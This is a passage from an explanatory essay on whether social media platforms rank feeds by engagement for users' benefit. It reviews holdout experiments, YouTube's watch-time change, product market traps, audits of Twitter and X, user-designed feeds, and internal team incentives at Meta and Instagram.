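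Twitter ran a much longer comparison. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological one. A 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich found that users in this holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Facebook's ten-day result could be a brief reaction to an unfamiliar feed, but Twitter's can't be, because it was measured years after the change. However, the number of posts seen measures how much people scroll, not how often they return. On how often they return, Cunningham and colleagues report only that several platforms have kept such holdouts and found substantially lower retention for months or years. Meta's 2020 experiments also found that people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without the usual ranking.

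None of these tests isolates engagement ranking. The ranked feed in each used the company's full system, which had hundreds of terms besides predicted engagement. Facebook's ranking, for example, sharply reduced posts from public pages that users didn't follow, because users kept complaining about their quality. The 2018 test brought those posts back, which may explain some of the 3% fall. A fixed rule could have kept them out without predicting engagement. In Twitter's holdout, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than in the ranked feed, which by then also used signals of quality.

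The comparison feeds weren't purely chronological, because Facebook kept its integrity rules, its variety rules, and a feature that moved posts back up when they received new comments. A strictly chronological feed might have lost more users.

Users had also built their networks under ranking. "Is Ranking Good?" argued that ranking brings the downside of accepting a friend "close to zero", because posts from a friend with no shared interests will rarely appear. People then accumulate friends they hardly care about and share less that is personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, turning ranking off fills the feed with posts from people whom users would never have added if their feed had been chronological, and ten days is too short to remove them. But Twitter's holdout users had years to change whom they followed and still saw far fewer posts, so networks built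 under ranking can't easily explain the whole effect.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that people use a ranked feed more than a roughly chronological one, but much weaker evidence that engagement is the best thing to rank by. To test that, a company would have to compare its feed with one it ranked just as carefully on other signals.

### YouTube's change to watch time

Defenders of engagement ranking also expect companies to correct a bad target, because users will otherwise gradually leave. Their main example is YouTube. Until 2012, its recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, whether or not people went on to watch them. YouTube then gave weight to watch time, the time people spend on a video. Its blog post explaining the change mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of how videos had attracted clicks.

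For example, one video might have a 10% chance of a click, and people who click watch for 20 seconds on average. Another might have a 4% chance of a click, and people who click watch for five minutes on average. Ranking on clicks puts the first video on top. But YouTube can expect 2 seconds of watch time each time it shows the first video and 12 seconds each time it shows the second, so ranking on watch time puts the second on top and reduces the number of clicks.

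According to Goodrow, clicks fell in the short run, but retention rose in the long run. A team that judged the change by two weeks of clicks would have rejected it. In 2016, YouTube engineers described their ranking goal as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. They wrote that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish.

This example supports the claim that companies value retention above engagement and will change a target to improve retention. The evidence is limited because Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of the loss or the gain, and the account comes from a YouTube executive.

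YouTube also had a commercial reason to make the change, since disappointed viewers may not return. It would have less reason to correct a target that kept people watching longer than they later thought wise. Watch time then became a target in its own right, as clicks had been. The year after the change, the company set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*. Goodrow defended that goal in court as a measure of value to users.

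### Comments and likes that benefit other people

A company may also favour engagement because one user's likes and comments make the platform better for others, a benefit that experiments on viewers mostly miss.

Suppose a platform tries a new ranking on 1% of its users, of whom 500,000 are active each day. The change makes them write 10,000 more comments a day, but 100 fewer of them open the app each day. If one in every 50 extra comments brings back somebody who would otherwise have stayed away, the comments add 200 active users, and the platform gains 100 users overall. But almost all of the 200 are outside the test group, so the experiment shows a loss of about 100.

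Cunningham says this is why platforms accept slightly lower measured retention. He also thinks experiments understate how much ranking as a whole adds to use. How far a company should go depends on the share of comments that bring someone back, which viewer experiments cannot measure. In the example, if only one comment in 200 did so, the change would lose the platform 50 users. The argument also supports favouring comments that their recipients welcome, since abuse may bring someone back to the app for one evening and then drive them away permanently.

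Some evidence suggests that people value their connections on a platform. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell and colleagues offered users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X in the United States money to deactivate their accounts for a month. Across 19,923 participants, the average value of a platform ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. The researchers attribute 8.1% of that value to direct connections on X and 23.7%, or about $24 a month, on Facebook. People who post on Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn also valued those platforms more. These estimates don't come from random changes to people's networks, so people with many connections may value a platform more for other reasons. The researchers also didn't measure what an extra comment is worth.

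The effects on people who post can also count against engagement ranking. Cunningham thinks Facebook alienated people who made good public posts, partly by letting copied material spread, and that they took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. An experiment on viewers would miss this loss too. If a copied post gets as many clicks as the original, viewers in the test are no worse off until the creators of originals stop posting.

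### Users who would prefer that the product did not exist

The plaintiff's lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," he replied, and said he didn't think it applied. If it did apply, users returning more often would be poor evidence that they benefit. Some economists argue that even users with perfect self-control can be worse off because a platform exists.

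Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea on more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Real payments depended on the answers, which gave students a reason to be honest. Active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

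The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the respondent's own. They told students that they would do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. This time, the average TikTok user would pay $24 to have the accounts deactivated, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

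Both sets of answers make sense if being the only person without the app is worse than living without it alongside everyone else. Using the averages for TikTok, and setting a world without TikTok at zero:

- a student who uses TikTok along with everyone else is at −$24
- a student who alone gives it up is at −$79

Using TikTok is therefore worth $55 to the student, the difference between the two amounts, even though the student would be $24 better off if nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Users who wished the platforms did not exist most often said they still used them for fear of missing out.

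In *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen put the revealed-preference objection to Haidt, a psychologist. If screen time makes young people so miserable, he asked, why don't they use new tools to reduce it? Haidt replied that no student can solve the problem alone, and cited this experiment. He slightly overstated its results when he said that most students would pay to be free of TikTok or Instagram, since the share for Instagram was 46%.

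A more practical objection is that the students may not represent users as a whole. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Students might also enjoy a four-week break with friends but still want TikTok back afterward. The researchers partly answer this by asking a hypothetical question, in which a large share of users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform.

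Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since on average they gave the Instagram version about a 45% chance. But those who thought it more likely were more willing to pay for it, so doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was. The researchers also repeated the experiment with map apps, and users placed a large positive value on keeping them for everyone. This makes it less likely that the method or a general dislike of technology companies produced the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

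Aral and colleagues estimate that each of the four platforms they studied gives American users between $53 billion and $215 billion of value a year. Such high values are compatible with a trap, because they also asked people to leave while everyone else stayed, and the students in the trap experiment wanted substantial payments for that too.

The trap argument has limited bearing on feed ranking. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about the existence of a platform, while a ranking experiment changes one user's feed and leaves everyone else's alone. Users in both groups therefore lose the same amount by staying away, so a difference in visits comes from the feed itself. A student could prefer a ranked Instagram to a chronological one and still prefer no Instagram to either. A critic who argues that people return more often to a ranked feed that is worse for them needs another explanation, such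 as a lack of self-control.

A launch to all users is different, because a ranking that draws more people in can also make it harder to stay out. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. They favour regulating features that do this, such as those that widen the divide between people with and without accounts. The company counts users as retained whether they return because the feed has improved or because staying away has become harder.

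## The case that engagement mismeasures what users want

Many critics of engagement ranking base their argument on users' lack of self-control. They think clicks, replies and viewing time measure impulse and attention, including angry attention, and that people often regret what they engaged with. If so, a model could predict engagement almost perfectly and still fill a feed with posts the user would rather not see.

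Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, says people engage with content "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it", and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar observation from Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

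### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host won't refill it.

Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. A reflective self weighs the whole visit against other uses of the time. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then scrolls on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Its interest in the feed survives each post with probability q. A post is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done. Kleinberg and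 colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so the average benefit and length of a visit are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit when the user is still interested, and the second covers the scrolling after that.

Suppose a post is worth 1.5 points, the time it takes would be worth 1 point elsewhere, and interest lasts for ten posts on average.

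| Feed | p | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, but interest lasts for 14 posts | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The user sees 14 posts per visit on two of these feeds, but gets seven times as much benefit from one as from the other. An experiment that measured only scrolling would show no difference between them. When p reaches 0.85, visiting would leave the user worse off, so they stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

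The company in the model wants to make users better off, and its only mistake is to treat scrolling as a sign of satisfaction. Appealing to impulse doesn't always harm users. If the posts that raised p to 0.5 were also more valuable, at 1.7 points each, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6. Whether more engagement helps or hurts users depends on which posts the company can choose from.

The model allows for the defenders' argument about retention, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps returning must expect some benefit. But retention shows only that the benefit is above zero. In the table, the benefit falls from 5 to 1 and the company loses no visits. On a real platform, users differ, so some would leave earlier than others, and their departure would give the company some warning. The model also assumes that people open the app deliberately. If they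 open it out of habit, even daily visits are weak evidence of benefit.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested whether serving people's impulses requires different recommendations from serving their ideals. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it at random or from one of the two predictions.

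When the two predictions pointed to different articles, 52% of people chose to read the one they were predicted to actually want, and 40% chose the one they were predicted to ideally want. All participants then read their article. Those with the "actual" article enjoyed it more (4.02 out of 7, against 3.52). Those with the "ideal" article felt better off for having read it (3.91 against 3.20) and were slightly more inclined to use the service again. The experiment supports the idea of a split between impulse and reflection, but each participant read only one article in a survey, and people who say they would use a service again may not do so. It also shows that ranking by ideals sacrifices some enjoyment, which is one of the things users want from a feed.

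### The 2023 audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online survey platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

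The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
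| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to a political out-group, compared with 38%. Participants judged the tone themselves, but the results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets.

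The last two rows matter most for the dispute over engagement. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the audit doesn't show that ranking gave them a feed they disliked. But 0.06 is a tiny gain for a system that had such a large effect on how much people used Twitter. For political tweets, users said they preferred the newest ones to those the ranking chose.

These differences don't come from engagement weights alone, because the ranked feed could include strangers' tweets, while the chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts participants followed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. Feeling worse about the other side just after reading a tweet is also not the same as a lasting change in political attitudes.

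Milli and colleagues then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. Compared with the ranked feed, it contained less anger, sadness and partisanship, and made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the ranked feed did, but about as much towards the other side.

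This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that asking users what they want will calm political argument. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The small pool of tweets may have made the problem look worse, because it included few civil tweets from opponents. Many tweets also tied, because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers ranked hostile tweets lower in a tie, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. However, that version added the researchers' judgement of what is good for users to the users' own.

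Users may also want posts that are false. In the studies behind *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo*, representative samples of Americans rated popular misinformation true 33.2% of the time when they judged it within 48 hours of its publication. Someone who believes a false story has no reason to ask for fewer like it. Critics raised a related objection to Facebook's plan to have users rate how much they trusted news sources. One told Poynter (2018) that the answers would reflect "audience bias more than any reasonable standard of trustworthiness". However, participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that users' answers about individual posts are usually consistent with measures of harmful content. A company could therefore use the answers in ranking, but it would still need separate checks for falsehood and abuse.

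### Users' values and X's For You feed

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The survey covered 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that posts expressed.

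The researchers estimated which values made posts from accounts each person followed more likely to reach the For You feed. Posts expressing obedience to rules, security and tradition were more likely to appear, and posts expressing caring, dependability and concern for others were less likely. Because the comparison covered only followed accounts, strangers' posts can't explain this result, though they might explain the Twitter audit's.

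The researchers then compared each person's ranking of their own values with the ranking of values in several other places. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the For You feed amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
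| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and the algorithm then favours posts that fit those values less well. The average correlation between users' values and those in the posts it amplified was −0.15, a modest mismatch. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). Participants underestimated the mismatch, and on average thought the feed slightly favoured their values.

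Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies make engagement a poor measure of what users want. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. In their account, when a Democrat replies to an infuriating post, the algorithm learns to predict more replies to such posts and shows more of them, which leads to more angry replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, but X's ranking weighted them heavily. If the 2023 weights still applied, replies would have contributed between half and two-thirds of the total score from these three actions.

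The evidence for this loop is thin. The study was observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs causal testing. Their data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65. The values in posts that Democrats replied to were also almost unrelated to Democrats' own values, so replies don't easily explain why the ranking correlates with those values at −0.23.

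Other people's behaviour may partly explain the party gap. Posts that were popular across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, and a post's general popularity helps to predict whether a given user will engage with it. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the gap could come from a larger supply of right-wing posts or from Democrats' greater readiness to argue, and declined to choose between them. Stanford's summary overstates the study's findings by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. The study found this kind of mismatch only in Democrats' replies.

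A separate audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found a similar gap between the parties. X's For You feed exposed left-leaning users to 80% more toxic content than the Following feed did, but had no significant effect on how much toxic content right-leaning users saw. It also increased right-leaning content for both groups by more than 22%.

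The best support for the reply mechanism comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the Stanford study by confirming that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger. Bier said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The boost for mutual followers in the August 2026 code is only fourfold. The Stanford results describe the feed of 2024, before both this change and the move to the Grok-based ranker.

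X had a plausible reason to weight replies heavily. Participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues generally found that higher-effort engagement, such as a long comment, mattered more for retention than a quick like. But angry replies also take effort, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish them from friendly ones.

### Feeds that users design

If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, a platform could let people set the goals of their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built for X that uses the same 19 values. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses. The user sets a slider from −1 to 1 for each value, and these settings are the weights in the value function.

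In one experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 62% of the time. People found it hard to see the effect of a combination of weights, even with values they had chosen.

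Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the order of the resulting feeds barely correlated with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every post in the test had already passed X's engagement ranking. Predicted engagement would vary less among those posts than among all candidates, which tends to lower any correlation. The experiments also tested whether people could recognise the feed, not whether they would rather use it, and each lasted a single session.

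Feeds like these could isolate people from other views. Epstein called the prospect of "value echo chambers" a "very scary and dark reality", though he speculated that many people want variety. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down.

People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to impress, the researchers had them design a feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But the study excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so it can't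 show how common the gap is. People choosing news for someone else may also pick what they think others ought to read.

Even people who answer honestly may not know what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues had 400 people describe an ideal feed for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Some participants then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humour feed. Of this group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Others revised their descriptions alone with similar written guidance, and they split almost evenly between the original and revised feeds. Stated preferences therefore depend partly on how much help people get in forming them, which is a problem for surveys that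 ask one quick question about a post.

Users' stated preferences also need updating. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, with 15 people over ten days. One group had to set and update their preferences unprompted. The other group got occasional prompts while scrolling, such as a suggestion to avoid video-game clips after they disliked one. The software then steered YouTube's recommendations by simulating viewing behaviour, and added or removed videos directly.

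People who received prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who didn't. Videos that users wanted made up 49% of the feed in the group with prompts and 20% in the group without them. The groups were very small, but the difference is consistent with how little people use feed controls elsewhere. People may forget the controls exist or doubt that they have any effect.

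More control takes work, however, and some people don't want it. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) gave 15 Bluesky users a tool that builds feeds from written instructions, and followed the users for several weeks. Participants found new material, filtered out toxic posts and felt more in control. Some enjoyed building feeds, while others struggled with the mental effort. Participants' feedback suggested combining written aims with engagement.

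## The case that team goals and authority decide the outcome

In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling that users had to turn on. As with other optional controls, few did, and at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document described in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Instagram's mental well-being team wanted the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on the team, told a federal jury in Oakland in August 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, explains that he meant measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products.

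In Volichenko's account, Instagram expected the default to reduce use, and somebody above the well-being team was unwilling to accept that. Nobody had assumed that people who scrolled more were more satisfied. Some former integrity staff and sociologists who study organisations think many disputes over feeds end this way. They say companies often know the trade-off, and the result depends on which metrics count towards people's performance ratings and who can refuse a launch. If they are right, a better measure of what users want will not change a feed until somebody with authority is accountable for that measure.

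### From a half-year goal to a launch

Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical platform in the wedding photo example wants to raise the weight on a reply from 3 to 10. The integrity team objects that the extra replies will include more abuse.

At the start of the half-year, the ranking team had its target for daily activity, and the integrity team promised to cut the prevalence of rule-breaking posts by 10%. Meta (2023) told the US Senate in written answers that managers rate each employee's performance and that pay depends on the rating. Half-yearly goals favour work that shows results within six months and that one team can claim. If a change slowly drives away people who write good posts, the loss may come two years later and affect nobody's rating.

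In the two-week experiment that comes next, replies and posts viewed rise as before, and prevalence appears to rise 2%, give or take 3%. A test this short favours metrics based on things people do many times a day.

The results then go to a launch review, where other teams can comment. In *Political Influences on Content Policy* (2020), a farewell post to Facebook colleagues that later leaked, Cunningham wrote that all significant changes to the News Feed and to recommendations went through a review that included the public policy team. Meta also told the Senate that many changes go through an "Integrity Review", in which staff from several functions look for potential abuses before launch. A launch review favours teams that can block a change, because a team that can only advise has to persuade colleagues who will get credit for launching it.

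The invented platform's guardrail blocks any proposal that causes a statistically significant rise in prevalence. This rise is not significant, so the proposal passes. Small losses can then add up over several launches. *Running IR Experiments with Real Users* (Buscher, 2022) gives an example of three experiments that each raise clicks with no apparent change in daily use, which is usually enough to declare a win. On the invented platform, if three launches each truly raise prevalence by 2%, all three have about a 40% chance of passing, which would leave prevalence 6% higher. A guardrail on a noisy metric therefore favours the team that proposes the change.

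The integrity team can still argue that a probable loss should count, and the two teams then bargain over how much of one team's goal to trade for the other's. The outcome favours whoever has the authority to set that rate. An agreed rate also has little effect if the company applies it at one stage and ignores it at another.

Cunningham gave an example in a second leaked note. Facebook's value function counted both the viewer's predicted engagement and the predicted "downstream" engagement from other people if the viewer passed the post on. To slow the spread of harmful posts, the company had begun to reduce the downstream part, a practice it called de-amplification. Cunningham believed that the company still counted downstream engagement in full in its experiments.

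Suppose a clickbait post can expect 0.1 engagements from the viewer and 0.4 from the viewer's friends. If the integrity team halves the weight on downstream engagement from friends, the post's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Another engineer then tests a bonus for headlines phrased as questions, which happens to raise the same post in the feed. The experiment still counts the full 0.5 engagements for each showing, so the engineer's change launches and unintentionally undoes the integrity team's work. Cunningham advised putting the company's preferences into team goals as well as into the formula. A colleague who had worked on de-amplification agreed with much of this but defended de-amplification as a compromise between the ideal and the possible. Another replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation was too poor for stronger direct demotions.

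In June, the holdout shows the combined effect of the half-year's launches. It can detect changes in slow or noisy metrics that no single test could, and the integrity team now sees that prevalence is 6% higher. But the comparison covers perhaps twenty launches and does not identify which ones caused the increase. The ranking team has already reported its gains, and anyone who wants to reverse a launch must now defend a proposal that lowers engagement.

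If the teams still disagree, they can appeal to a manager above both of them. Appeals favour the goal that this manager is responsible for and the team that writes the summary the manager reads. They also suit large disputes better than small ones. If the lowest-ranking manager above both teams runs the whole app, the integrity team can't appeal every time prevalence may have risen by 2%.

### Why a noisy metric loses

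With the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the formula that Chou gives for the size of an experiment simplifies to roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

users in each group, where σ is the metric's standard deviation and δ is the size of the effect.

Suppose engagement has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Detecting a 0.5% change then takes 16/0.005², or 640,000, users per group. Detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations in a satisfaction survey takes 160,000 answers per group. If 1% of users answer, each group needs 16 million users. Instagram, with 2 billion daily users, could run such a test, but a platform with 30 million users could not.

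Two platforms in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had tried using surveys of users' satisfaction with the product to judge launches or longer-term progress. Participants agreed that most ranking changes moved the answers too little for an experiment to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

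The prevalence of rule-breaking posts is hard to measure because they are rare. Meta reported that hate speech accounted for about 0.02% of views in the third quarter of 2022. A company would need about 8 million randomly sampled, labelled views in each group to detect a 10% change in that rate. Classifiers can label views cheaply, but their errors then affect the result.

The effect of survey noise on launch decisions depends on whether the company requires proof of harm or proof of safety. In an experiment with 640,000 users per group, a 1% response rate gives 6,400 survey answers from each. If the company blocks only statistically significant declines, it will catch a change that truly lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations about 8% of the time. If it instead requires the ranking team to show that satisfaction has not fallen by more than 0.02 standard deviations, about four in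 five changes with no effect on satisfaction would fail the test.

An integrity team can improve its position by choosing a narrower goal. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it quite difficult to increase general well-being. But a team with a narrow goal may work on the problems it can measure, whether or not they are the worst ones.

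Cunningham gives two further reasons why Facebook was slow to improve the quality of posts. Predicting engagement is a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended and hard to validate. Judging quality also exposes a company to charges of political bias. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgement to pick trending topics, it shut down many projects that relied on such judgement. In 2020, News Feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to users' preferences.

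Staff who want to reduce harmful posts therefore have a reason to describe the work in terms their colleagues already accept. In the de-amplification note, Cunningham guessed that integrity staff struggled to get approval for stronger demotions, so they started projects that were nominally about user value and then chose among them by how much they cut prevalence. He sees something similar at Google, whose Jigsaw group defines a toxic comment partly as one "likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition implies that toxic comments hurt retention, but Cunningham thinks that removing offensive content often reduces it. If he is right, teams that argue this way will often lose the argument when someone tests it.

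### The public policy team's veto

The policy team often prevails even though its goal is the least measurable, so measurability can't be the only thing that decides these disputes. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, Cunningham reported that Facebook's policy and communications teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In July 2020, for example, a set of changes to group recommendations failed because they would have noticeably reduced the reach of some publishers. The stated worry was that this would lead to accusations of bias against "certain political entities" during the US election. No experiment was needed to support that prediction before the changes were stopped.

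The policy team also influenced enforcement. Facebook reduced the reach of publishers that repeatedly posted misinformation, and in early 2020 the team challenged several of these "repeat offender" designations. According to Cunningham, most of the challenges concerned large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU. One request described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain in public.

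In 2019, a fact-checker rated as false a video about whether abortion is ever medically necessary. Republican senators complained, and Facebook reclassified the video as ineligible for fact-checking under a draft policy that, as far as Cunningham knew, it never formally released. The fact-checking network later upheld the rating, though it found that the checkers should have disclosed their ties to advocacy groups.

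Cunningham wanted a firewall between content policy and the staff who deal with governments, like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had publicly made a similar argument that May, objecting that a single policy organisation was responsible both for the platform's rules and for keeping governments happy.

Some colleagues disagreed in the comments. One thought Facebook already removed too much speech and that Cunningham was asking it to become more opinionated. Another mostly agreed with him but feared that acting on his points would make governments more likely to break up or ban the company, putting the good it did elsewhere at risk. Facebook said that policy staff contribute translation, political context and knowledge of regulatory risk. Cunningham replied that a separate team could supply the context.

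A critic chose these examples. They show that the policy team could stop a ranking change, but not how many changes it reviewed and let through. The pattern among publishers is also weaker evidence because outsiders don't know how many liberal publishers were in a position to appeal. If Facebook had designated few of them, even an impartial team would have spent most of its time on conservative cases.

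### What reaches the people who decide

Senior managers can weigh a trade-off only if they hear about both sides. In July 2023, Instagram designers and their colleagues prepared a presentation on teenagers' safety for Adam Mosseri, who has run the app since 2018. It included a figure showing that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was two and a half times as large among teenagers as among adults. Teenagers also saw content that Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them at 1.5 times the adult rate.

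Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, which covers his testimony of 25 August 2026, reports that a company lawyer told the staff to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Michigan Public quotes a different phrase from the staff's messages, "litigation exposure", which suggests the lawyer may have been more concerned with what a court could later prove Mosseri knew than with what he knew.

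Mosseri testified that the instruction was "news to me" and that he had never discussed restricting his own access to information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he was surprised because nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. But he said that he was eventually allowed to give the figures orally and that the presentation linked to reports containing them. Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, he called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts, which have stricter default settings. The instruction made the figures easier to miss, but Mosseri could still get them, and it did not prevent the company from acting.

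When Instagram introduced its Take a Break reminder, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. He agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used it. If 1.8% of teenagers turned the reminder on and 90% of them kept it on, it stayed on for about 1.6% of all teenagers.

Other reports suggest that leaders had heard warnings and did not always act on them. CBS News, citing The Wall Street Journal's September 2021 reporting, said that researchers had warned top Instagram executives about the app's potential harms. Varnham O'Regan and Huang, writing for the technology news site The Information, found that Instagram under Mosseri, while under pressure to compete with TikTok, had not adopted some safety measures that employees had pressed for.

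### Engagement, public debate and well-being

Seven researchers at Stanford and Northeastern universities looked for these conflicts in the way Meta justifies itself. For a study published in 2024, they read the company's public material from 2010 onwards, including blog posts, interviews, research papers and the 2012 filing for its sale of shares. They also used leaked documents and earlier scholarship. They grouped the justifications into three "logics", each with its own picture of users and its own measures of success:

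- The engagement logic, addressed mainly to advertisers and investors, treats users as an audience and counts active users, interactions and revenue.
- The public debate logic treats users as citizens and looks at voter turnout and quality scores.
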